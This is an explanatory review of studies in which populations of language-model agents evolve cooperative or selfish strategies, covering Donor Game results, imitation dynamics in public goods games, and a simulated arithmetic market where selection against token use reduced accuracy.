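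In another variant, a donor could spend *x* units to destroy 2*x* of the recipient's units instead of donating. Experiments with people have found that such costly punishment can support cooperation. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65%, with little effect on their wealth. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, but their average wealth rose and more of their runs succeeded.

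Agents punished each other so rarely that punishment itself can hardly have caused Claude's improvement. The five runs had 7,200 encounters (6 pairs × 12 rounds × 2 games × 10 generations × 5 runs), and agents used punishment in 0.06% of them, or about four. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. The extra wording may also have changed the strategies in some other way, or the five runs with punishment may have done better by chance than the five without it.

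Later work on a different game makes Gemini's trouble look less unusual. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot that benefits everybody. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered simulated players' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The agents tended to punish those who had contributed most. Where this tendency was strongest, it appeared in the first round, so it was not revenge.

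### Selection or a generous rewriter

The experiment has no neutral control, and its results are consistent with a mutation bias, which Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they cannot rule out. In each model's most successful run, Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. This difference between new agents and survivors is part of the transmission term in the Price equation.

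The evidence for selection is weaker. In the best Claude run, survivors had been more generous than the removed agents in six of the ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Random survival would produce this result in about half of the generations, so Claude's six is close to chance. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect "quite weak". The GPT-4o figure suggests that selection may have worked against generous agents in that run, but it is only a single run.

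Mutation bias could in principle produce the whole result. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) proves, for a class of simple games, that a strong enough bias towards cooperation keeps players cooperating more than half the time even when defection has the higher payoff. A bias towards defection can likewise keep cooperation below half when cooperation has the higher payoff.

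A control of five neutral runs would have been affordable at about $51, since one Claude run cost $10.21. Newcomers are told in the prompt that they are reading advice from the best-performing half. The control should keep that sentence, even though it would be false, because the words "best-performing" may themselves affect what a model writes.

Agents also had instructions to finish with as many units as possible and knew that the best-performing half would survive. A newcomer could therefore work out a better strategy from the survivors' scores without relying on selection. GPT-4o's late strategies refer to conserving resources, which may be a direct, if short-sighted, response to the stated goal. The decline in giving is therefore not evidence that selfishness spreads when agents haven't been told to pursue their own interests. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem in their market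 by telling agents nothing about the payment rule.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) takes this objection further. It argues that the experimenter supplies both the structure of the game and the agents' goal, so the outcome follows largely from the payoffs and does not show what language models would prioritize on their own. This is a good reason not to call the agents' generosity spontaneous. But populations of the three models developed differently under the same payoffs and instructions, so the difference must come from the models, whether from how they play, how they write strategies, or both.

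The divergence between models is the study's firmest result, and the declines in all five GPT-4o runs are hard to attribute to drift. The variation among Claude's runs is also real, but more runs are needed to confirm its link to first-generation giving. Anagnou and Salge propose that a shared habit counts as a norm only if the agents' reactions to one another maintain it and repeated runs can settle on different habits. Claude's populations may meet the second condition, but ten generations are too few to tell whether they had settled.

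### The successors of the three models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Studies of other games suggest that the 2024 models' results would poorly predict those of newer models.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, without any evolution. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, Anthropic's larger models cooperated in 69% to 71.5% of their decisions. The rate for Google's models rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. If a population's outcome does depend on how generously its agents start,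 changes of this size between model versions could reverse it.

Affonso also found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of a ten-round game but never in the tenth, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Such differences don't show up in the Donor Game because its agents do not know when the game will end.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does include selection. It puts strategies from newer models into simulated populations that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies. The outcome correlated most strongly with the company behind the model, as the Donor Game might suggest, but the ranking was different. GPT-5.4 Mini, which the study treats as GPT-4o's successor, reached cooperative outcomes in 70% of runs with one prompting method.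 With Gemini 2.5 Flash, aggressive strategies took over in up to 77% of runs in one set of populations.

Indifference to reputation probably does not explain GPT-4o's poor results. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) told models before a 20-round prisoner's dilemma whether their partner had a cooperative or a competitive reputation. This affected GPT-4o far more than Claude 3.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, which relied more on what the partner then did. In the Donor Game, a model that reacts strongly to signs of stinginess could reduce giving across a population, since every small gift gives the next donor a reason to give less. Newer models from the same three companies also relied mainly on their partner's reputation and conduct.

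Models may also judge the same conduct differently. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to assess donors and then simulated populations that followed each model's standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments hardly changed with the names and setting of the story, while Grok 2's varied more. If members of a population disagree about who deserves help, they will find it harder to tell justified punishment from selfishness.

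### Gossip instead of a record

Vallinder and Hughes's program gives every donor an accurate record, which agents outside a laboratory may not have. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the record with gossip. After each encounter in a similar donation game, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Partners never meet again, and agents are told to look after their own long-term interest.

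Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything in a game with no fixed end. The other two, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave in 36% and 8% of rounds. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% to 100%. Agents learned to refuse a planted free rider as complaints about it accumulated. Replacing the gossip messages with a bare good-or-bad signal sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents were told what the signal meant.

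This experiment had no generations and no selection, so reputation can produce cooperation among language model agents without evolution. Under comparable conditions, giving may rise over ten generations less because of selection than because agents get better at using reputations that were available from the start.

Zhu and colleagues also criticize the original design for using a game with a fixed number of rounds, in which self-interested players should never cooperate. A gift in the last round cannot earn a reward, so nobody should give in that round. That removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first. When Zhu and colleagues told agents how many rounds there would be, models trained to reason at length mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models gave anyway. Vallinder and Hughes had withheld the number, so their agents could not reason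 backwards from a known last round. But the agents still knew that the game would end, and a more capable model might give that fact more weight.

*CoopEval* (2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. It found that recent models consistently defect when they play a social dilemma only once. Among capable models, enforceable contracts and a mediator who decides on the players' behalf supported cooperation most effectively, ahead of reputation and repeated play.

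### Populations of one model

Every population in the Donor Game study used a single base model, and no published version seems to mix models. GPT-4o agents ended up poor among other GPT-4o agents, but they might not lose to Claude agents in a mixed group, where they could keep their own money and collect gifts from more generous neighbours.

The Claude strategy that opens with 62% shows how this might happen. When its partners give 89%, its upper limit, it does too. It gives only 25% to a recipient that gave nothing in the previous round, but it penalises only recipients that gave less than 24%. One that gave exactly 24% would still receive about 59% if the rest of the chain had been generous. By a rough calculation, if everyone else followed this strategy exactly, an agent that always gave 24% would be about a tenth ahead of its neighbours after 12 rounds, while one that gave nothing would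 be far behind them. The strategy thus protects a population against outright free riders but not against moderately stingy agents, which may never have appeared in ten generations of rewriting by the same model.

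## Strategies that spread by imitation in larger populations

Each Donor Game population had 12 agents, all running the same base model, so no company's agents could displace another's. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put strategies from three companies' models into one population of 512 simulated users. Each user has an agent that plays a game for them, and users tend to copy the model and instruction of peers who earn more. Much of the cooperation survived when the agents played in groups of 4, but little survived in groups of 64.

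### From an instruction to a program

The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies under a Collective instruction and 512 under a Selfish one, for a total of 9,216. The prompts expressed each instruction with four synonyms, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". The models also turned the strategies into short programs. The simulations then needed no language model, which made it practical to run 2,000 generations 100 times for each setting.

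The three games work as follows.

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.
- **Collective risk.** If at least half the players contribute, everyone receives a benefit worth twice a contribution. If fewer do, the contributors have paid for nothing.
- **Common pool.** Players harvest from a stock that regrows, such as fish, and take either a single or a double share each round. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes a single share and disappears if everyone takes a double one.

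After each round, an agent learns how many of its opponents cooperated but not which ones, so it cannot single out a free rider the way a donor in the Donor Game can.

Each user inherits a model paired with an instruction and draws a strategy from the set written for that pair. There are six pairs, and users occasionally switch between them at random, which keeps unpopular pairs from disappearing for good. Because no model rewrites anything during the simulation, the mutation bias that complicates the Donor Game cannot arise. But selection can only act on strategies that existed at the start.

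### The copying rule

A user compares payoffs with a peer and copies the peer's pair with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, and *β* sets how strongly users respond to it. Theorists call this the Fermi rule, after a formula of the same shape in physics. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. In the main runs *β* was 1, which gives

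- *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*) ≈ 0.27 when the peer did as badly as possible and the user as well as possible,
- *p* = 0.5 when they did equally well,
- *p* = 1 / (1 + 1/*e*) ≈ 0.73 when the peer did as well as possible and the user as badly as possible.

Users often copy someone who did worse, because a performance gap of 0.1 raises the probability of copying the better performer only from 0.50 to about 0.52. Small advantages still matter in a population of 512 over 2,000 generations.

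Between these limits the rule is almost a straight line, so a pair's success depends on its average payoff and hardly at all on an occasional lucky game. As a result, raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 changed little.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

The table shows the share of users with a Collective instruction and the population's welfare, which is total earnings on a scale from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

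| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Three of the six pairs are Collective, so about half the users would be Collective if payoffs had no influence on copying. Compared with that baseline, imitation reduced the Collective share in five of the six settings, and the reduction was much larger in large groups.

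The instructions only partly predict what agents did. In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of choices that were contributions, because each contribution adds one unit to the group's total. In groups of 4, agents contributed 65% of the time, although only 40% of users were Collective. Even if the Collective users' agents always contributed, the Selfish users' agents must have contributed at least 42% of the time. In groups of 64, agents contributed 4% of the time with 11% Collective users, so even the Collective users' agents contributed at most about a third of the time.

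The populations scored 23% in the collective risk game, which is no better than if every agent had kept its money. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores about 24% on this scale. That is above the minimum because welfare is lowest when slightly less than half the group contributes, since those players pay and the group still misses the target.

### Why small groups can protect cooperation

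Part of the explanation is that players in larger groups get back less of what they contribute. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/4, or 0.5, in a group of 4 but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64. The net loss from contributing almost doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97.

The common pool game shows the same effect over time. Suppose one player always takes a double share while the others always take a single one. In a group of 4, the stock shrinks to less than half within 20 rounds, and the greedy player ends up with only about 15% more than it would have by always taking a single share. In a group of 64, one player barely affects the stock, and the gain is about 97%.

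In a small group, a single player can also change what everyone else does. Willis and colleagues publish a typical Collective program and a typical Selfish program for the public goods game. GPT-5.4 Mini's Collective program contributes as long as at least half the group, itself included, contributed in the previous round. Its Selfish program keeps its unit for two rounds, starts contributing if at least half its opponents contributed in both, and keeps its unit again in the last round. In a group of these two programs, cooperation lasts only if at least half the members are Collective.

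Suppose 40% of users are Collective. In a group of 4, a user's choice of program decides the outcome if exactly one of the other three is Collective, which happens 43% of the time. In a group of 64, exactly 31 of the other 63 must be Collective, which happens about 3% of the time. When the choice is decisive in a group of 4, the Collective program earns 37 units over 20 rounds and the Selfish program earns 20.5. On average across all possible groups, the Collective program earns about 6.5 units more than the Selfish one in groups of 4 and about 0.5 less in groups of 64.

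With only these two programs, Collective users would settle at a share of about 80% in groups of 4, twice their share in the simulation. The example illustrates the mechanism, but the effect is weaker in the simulation because the full sets of programs are much more varied.

An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, suggested instead that some small groups consist entirely of Collective agents by chance, earn a great deal, and are widely copied. If half the users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of 4 is entirely Collective, but practically no groups of 64 are. However, when groups form at random, a Selfish user is just as likely as a Collective user to meet three Collective partners, and with the two programs above earns slightly more from them. Chance grouping therefore helps Collective agents spread only if adding one more of them changes how the rest of the group behaves.

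### What theory predicts and what the models add

Game theorists knew about the effect of group size long before language models. As *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* explains, evolutionary game theory predicts that cooperation in public goods games collapses without some additional mechanism to support it. Repeated play can provide that support, but less easily in larger groups. Simulations in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* likewise found that the success of simple reciprocal strategies depends critically on group size. However, in Zhang and Perc's (2016) model, presented in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, strategies that respond to others' contributions stabilized cooperation even under strong competition within groups.

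Cooperation can also persist in large groups. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) had people play a public goods game in groups of 39 on average. After each round, everyone also played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had refused to cooperate. The agents in the imitation study could not respond to individuals this way, so its results for groups of 64 apply to large anonymous groups.

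The models determine how cooperative the competing strategies are. In theory, the least cooperative strategies should spread in large groups, but theory cannot predict which company's model will write them. In the runs with 16 games per generation and groups of 64, users of GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish instruction made up 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk game. In the common pool game, the most common pairing of model and instruction was Claude Haiku with a Selfish instruction, at 36%.

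Gemini's Selfish strategies were more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the opening round. Willis and colleagues consider this a key reason why, of the three models, Gemini's agents did best when they played among themselves. In the common pool game, when the instruction used the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies closer to their Selfish ones than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

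Changing *β* shows how much of the outcome depends on selection. As *β* approaches zero, users copy each other regardless of payoff, as in a neutral control. In the public goods game with groups of 4, the Collective share was 53% at a *β* of 0.25, 40% at 1 and 18% at 4. With groups of 64, it was 23%, 11% and 4%. These declines are good evidence that selection reduced the Collective share. The collective risk game in groups of 4 is an exception, with shares of 26%, 18% and 24% at the same *β* values.

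In the common pool game with groups of 4, stronger selection reduced the Collective share from 61% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 83% to 94%. Under stronger selection, 87% of users had Gemini with a Selfish instruction, and Gemini's Selfish strategies managed the stock well in small groups. An observer who looked only at the instructions would have wrongly expected the stock to collapse.

The margins of error in these figures, mostly one or two percentage points, reflect only the randomness in who copied whom. All 100 runs used the same strategies, so the margins do not measure how much the results would change if the models wrote a new set. The simulated users also choose based only on payoffs, whereas real users may stay with a familiar brand or be put off by the expense or effort of switching.

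### Two-player games in a population of 12

An earlier study by the same group used the prisoner's dilemma, in which agents meet in pairs and can respond to each other directly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every model and style of prompt. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Each player earned 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other 0.

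The populations had 12 players and followed a Moran process, a standard model in which one individual is replaced at a time. The program picks a player to copy with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This continues until all 12 have the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, which serves as a neutral baseline.

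In runs that started with four players of each kind, aggressive strategies took over 4% to 19% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected from chance. Selection can favour either aggressive or cooperative players, depending on which is already common. With Claude's strategies from the basic version of the prompt, for example, aggressive players in an evenly mixed population averaged about 1.5 points per round and cooperative ones 2.4, because the cooperative and neutral players did well with each other. But a lone cooperative player among 11 aggressive ones would average 1.41, compared with 1.55 for the aggressive players.

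Cooperation was more fragile when each player's move had a 10% chance of being reversed by accident. With the basic prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies scored about 2 points per round against each other, down from almost 3, because accidental defections set off retaliation. In evenly mixed populations, aggressive strategies took over more often, in 15% to 37% of cases.

Asking a model to criticize and rewrite its strategy raised the payoffs of aggressive strategies, largely because the revised versions cooperated more. Willis and colleagues warn that this could make aggression more viable. But as with Gemini's Selfish strategies, an "aggressive" strategy that succeeds by cooperating may do less harm than its name suggests.

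### Do newer models do worse?

The February version of the imitation study claimed that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for society when agents put individual gain first. The revised paper dropped the older models and tested only three recent ones, so it neither supports nor refutes that claim.

The original evidence was mixed. The February version compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini with three openly available models, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. In the common pool game, groups with mostly selfish instructions did better with Llama and Mistral than with Claude, Gemini or GPT. But Mistral wrote nearly the same strategies whatever the instructions, so its groups may have done better only because it failed to follow the selfish ones. DeepSeek R1 is stronger evidence for the claim, since its groups earned well in the public goods game even when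 every agent had a selfish instruction. The models also differed in size and training, so age may not have been the cause.

The ranking of companies also changed between the versions. In the February version, Claude with a selfish instruction dominated at least 98 of 100 runs in every game with groups of 64. In the revised paper, GPT-5.4 Mini took its place in two games. The revision changed the prompts, the copying rule and two of the models at once, so the cause of the switch is unclear.

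*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* is a closer comparison because it applied the protocol of the 2025 prisoner's dilemma study to later models. With the basic prompt and an even starting mixture, aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini, compared with 14% with GPT-4o. Cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies did in the other two. The 77% rate of aggressive takeovers with Gemini 2.5 Flash came from noisy populations that began with 8 aggressive players out of 12, where aggressive strategies would take over 67% of the time by chance alone.

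These results are evidence against a general decline, but they come from a two-player game. They also rest on only one set of strategies per model. Each model turned its own strategies into code, whereas GPT-4o wrote all the programs in the 2025 study. Testing the February claim properly would require older and newer models from the same company, given the same prompts, in groups of 4 and groups of 64.

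### Evolving the text itself

The strategies in these imitation studies never change, but *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (ICML 2026) let prompts evolve by copying and mutation. Fifty GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations, with strategies written in English, French or Hindi. The agents were connected in networks of different shapes, which determined who could interact with whom.

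Cooperation persisted in every language and network, and was highest in scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It swung most widely when every agent was connected to every other, or when all connections ran through one central agent. Populations with French prompts were the most volatile, those with English prompts kept a balanced mixture, and those with Hindi prompts drifted towards defection.

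The base model and the game were the same in all three languages, so payoffs alone cannot explain such differences. GPT-4o might act differently on a Hindi prompt, or it might shift strategies towards defection when it rewrites them in Hindi. In most networks, more cooperative agents tended to have higher fitness, and the strength of this relationship depended on the language. If it also held within each generation of the Hindi populations, selection favoured cooperation, and the rewriting step would be the likely cause of the shift towards defection. A neutral control in each language would test this directly.

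In an early experiment, Suzuki and Arita (2024), *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, evolved descriptions written in ordinary language. Each of the 30 agents had a sentence of about ten words as its genome, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." Meta's Llama 2 read the sentence and chose whether to cooperate after each of the 16 possible histories of the previous two rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These 16 choices were the agent's strategy. Agents with higher payoffs left more copies. Each copy had a 5% chance of mutation, in which the model rephrased the sentence to sound either more cooperative or more selfish, at random.

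Suzuki and Arita ran 15 populations for 1,000 generations. In one they describe in detail, cooperation stayed near 5% until about generation 300, climbed in stages to about 75% by generation 850, and fell to 15% within about 50 more generations. Someone who stopped the run at generation 300 would have drawn the opposite conclusion about where evolution was heading from someone who stopped it at generation 850.

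A successful description could also mislead a human reader. Agents whose descriptions included "caring" were among the best at defecting against cooperative partners. One such description combined a priority on personal growth and recognition with "genuinely caring for others' feelings." Opponents never saw the descriptions, so the word affected play only through the choices Llama 2 made when it read them. *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later extended this approach by adding direct psychological measurements of the evolving personalities.

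Suzuki and Arita also ran a control without a language model, in which the list of 16 choices was itself the genome and mutations flipped one or two of them at random. Cooperation averaged 50% in the control and 31% in the original experiment. The difference could come from how Llama 2 turned sentences into behaviour, since it cooperated in only about 70% of histories when given the most cooperative founding description and in about 10% when given the most selfish. It could also come from the different mutations, because random flips without selection would produce 50% cooperation on average. Running both versions with random survival would show how much each average depends on selection.

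## A simulated market that removes bankrupt agents

Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment had a neutral control, unlike the Donor Game. Twenty agents answer arithmetic problems for pay, and a program replaces any agent that runs out of money with a rewritten copy of a profitable one. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When it charged for response length instead, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though that market paid the same for right and wrong answers.

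This experiment is more like an experiment with microbes than any other in which language model agents compete. The agents have no information that they are competing, and each condition has ten replicate runs.

### How the market works

Every agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The inherited text is the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each request. The original prompt described Claude as an assistant for "an arithmetic-answering service" and instructed it to submit its answer with a tool. Claude rewrote this prompt to produce the 20 founders of each run.

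Each round then has four steps.

1. Every agent receives the same new problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submits an answer.
2. The program pays each agent 100 units for answering, right or wrong, and then deducts any fines or charges.
3. It removes agents whose balance has fallen below zero.
4. To fill each gap, it picks at random one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round played and has Claude rewrite that agent's prompt. The new agent starts with 1,000 units, as the founders did.

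The agents are never told the payment rule, their balance or whether an answer was correct, and they remember nothing from earlier rounds. When Claude rewrites the prompt, it is told only to produce a variation, so it can't aim at profit. It can still guess what would help, because it can see from the prompt that the job is arithmetic.

The neutral condition had no money. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. All three conditions used the same ten sets of 25 problems, so an easy or difficult last problem could not favour one condition.

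### What it takes to stay solvent

In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units and earns 100, for a net loss of 400. A new agent that gets its first two problems wrong has 200 units left, and a third mistake bankrupts it. If an agent answers correctly with probability *p*, its expected profit per round is

100 − 500(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 400

so it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. An agent with the founders' average accuracy of 37% loses 215 units per round and lasts about five rounds. One with an accuracy of 94% gains 70 units per round.

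The token market charges one unit for each token of output and nothing for mistakes, so an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The average agent used 309 tokens in the first round. At that rate, it loses 209 units per round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that used 443 tokens, the eventual average in the accuracy market, would go bankrupt in the third.

The program selects agents both by removing those that go bankrupt and by ranking the survivors to choose parents. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. The ranking makes it more like breeding than like Lenski's daily transfers, in which nobody ranks the bacteria.

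The ranking is also noisy. In the accuracy market, an agent that solved the only problem it has seen earns a profit of 100 units per round, the highest possible. One that solved 19 out of 20 earns 75. A lucky newcomer can therefore become a parent ahead of an agent with a long and nearly perfect record.

### Opposite outcomes from the same starting point

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
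|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The evolved prompts differed clearly between the markets. Those from the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations, while those from the token market included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". These are excerpts chosen as examples, so they don't show how common each phrase was.

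Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as one observation in their statistical analysis and adjusted for making 12 comparisons. In both markets, accuracy and token use changed significantly between the first and last rounds, and no run went against the trend.

The changes in the neutral control were sizeable but not significant. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, slightly more than it fell in the token market, with a p-value of 0.039 before adjustment and 0.117 after. Because there were only ten runs and they varied a good deal, the lack of significance is weak evidence against a mutation bias, and the researchers say they cannot rule one out. Claude may well tend to add advice about care and method whenever it rewrites a prompt for an arithmetic assistant.

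Comparing each market with the control is therefore more informative than measuring the change within each market. In the last round, every run of the token market used fewer tokens than every run of the control. When each token-market run was paired with each control run, the token-market run was less accurate in 96 of the 100 pairs. The accuracy-market run was more accurate than the control run in 84 of 100 pairs (adjusted p = 0.041) but used more tokens in only 67 (p = 0.212). Pilgrim and colleagues so attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which rewriting alone might have produced.

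The control may be too severe a test for the accuracy market. It replaced 50 agents over 25 rounds, while the accuracy market replaced only 18 or 19, so mutation bias could act nearly three times as often in the control. If the bias builds up with each rewriting, rewriting caused less of the accuracy market's rise than the control suggests. A better-matched control would remove random agents in the same numbers and rounds as a particular market run.

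Turnover in the token market was almost the same as in the control, and any mutation bias in the token market worked against selection. This may explain why the average agent still used 160 tokens and lost 60 units in the last round. Rewriting would have kept producing long-winded agents as the market bankrupted them.

### Selection on one trait moves another

Across the 1,751 agents in all three conditions, average accuracy and average token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was about as strong within each condition, including the control, so selection did not create it. Claude gets more of these problems right when it writes out its working, and a prompt that discourages writing also makes it less likely to do so.

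Breeders have long known that selection for one trait can change others, and the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande put this into an equation. Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, give it as

Δ**z** = **Gβ**

Here Δ**z** lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation. **β** lists the selection gradients, which measure how much fitness changes with each trait when the other traits stay the same. **G** is a table that contains the heritable variance of each trait and the heritable covariance of each pair. For accuracy (*a*) and token use (*t*), the equation gives

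change in accuracy = *G*ₐₐ*β*ₐ + *G*ₐₜ*β*ₜ

The first product is the direct response to selection on accuracy, and the second is the correlated response to selection on token use. In the token market, accuracy has no effect on an agent's balance, so *β*ₐ and the direct response are both zero. Longer answers reduce the balance, so *β*ₜ is negative. Because accuracy and token use rise together, *G*ₐₜ is positive. The second product is therefore negative, and accuracy falls.

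Suppose the heritable part of token use has a standard deviation of 150 tokens, that of accuracy has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The covariance *G*ₐₜ is then 0.8 × 40 × 150 = 4,800. Reducing token use by 150 tokens through direct selection requires a *β*ₜ of −150 / 150², or −1/150. The expected change in accuracy is 4,800 × (−1/150), a fall of 32 percentage points. At this correlation, selection on token use alone changes accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in token use.

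The equation helps explain the mechanism here but is not a forecast. As *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* explains, it assumes an infinitely large, sexually reproducing population in which many genes each have a tiny effect. The market, by contrast, has 20 agents with one parent each, and rewriting a single sentence can change an agent's behaviour completely. The equation also leaves out mutation bias. The measured 0.82 is a correlation between the traits of agents, whereas **G** covers only the part that copies inherit. Estimating that part would require comparing parents with their copies.

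Correlated responses do not always go as predicted in biology either. Zu and colleagues analysed an experiment in which researchers bred field mustard plants for tall or short stature over three generations, with a randomly chosen control line. The 12 scent compounds and three measures of flower size were all positively correlated with height, so they should have increased in the tall line and decreased in the short one. Most of the scents did, but the flowers grew larger in the short line and hardly changed in the tall one. The table **G** also changed, with the heritable variance in height falling from about 23 to about 3 square centimetres in the tall line. An experimenter who measures a correlation at the start of a run therefore can't assume it will last.

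### Correlated response or neglect?

A trait can also deteriorate because selection has stopped maintaining it. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks feed on glucose, and over time some of them became worse at growing on other nutrients. This could be a correlated response, if mutations that improve growth on glucose impair growth on other nutrients. Or mutations that damage unused abilities may accumulate because they do no harm in the flask.

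In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) measured growth on a range of nutrients. After 20,000 generations, there were 165 cases of faster growth than the ancestors' and 99 of slower growth. After 50,000 generations, slower growth was more common, by 167 cases to 119, but mainly because of strains with faulty DNA repair, which mutate about 100 times as fast. In strains with normal repair, improvements still outnumbered declines. Leiby and Marx concluded that accumulated mutations were the main cause of the declines. An earlier study had favoured trade-offs because it measured respiration, which is a poor guide to growth.

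The same alternative explanation applies to the token market, which did not reward accuracy. If rewriting tended to damage the instructions that make an agent accurate, accuracy would have declined there even without a link to token use. The neutral control is good evidence against this explanation, because it did not reward accuracy either, and accuracy rose.

### A correlation chosen in advance

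Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depends on writing out the steps. They also switched off Claude's extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that, without written steps, language models quickly fail at multiplication as the numbers get longer. They often get the first digit of a product right but the middle digits wrong.

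Lee, Che and Peng (2025) had also measured the trade-off between length and accuracy earlier, in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* They tried 31 prompts on several models, and most of the prompts asked for shorter working in different ways. On a set of mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% with 324 tokens when told to think step by step, 77% with 130 tokens when told to use only numbers or equations, and 48% with 8 tokens when told to give only the answer. Most of the prompts lay close to a single curve of accuracy against length, so the length of the working mattered much more than its style.

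Accuracy on that curve stays nearly flat over a large reduction in length and then drops. Lee and colleagues propose that this happens because each question requires a minimum number of tokens, below which a model almost always fails. The market's problems are all of one kind and probably have similar minimums. If the minimum is above 100 tokens, as seems likely, no agent in the token market could reliably answer correctly and stay solvent. The collapse in accuracy would then depend heavily on the price. If tokens had cost a fifth as much, an agent using 443 of them would have made a small profit. Few agents would have gone bankrupt, so selection for short answers would have been weak.

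The correlation can reverse when the reasoning is much longer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a test in which a model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern as common. In a population of agents that think for too long, *G*ₐₜ would be negative, and a charge for tokens could make the agents more accurate. The correlation might also largely disappear if the agents had a calculator, because a short answer could then be correct.

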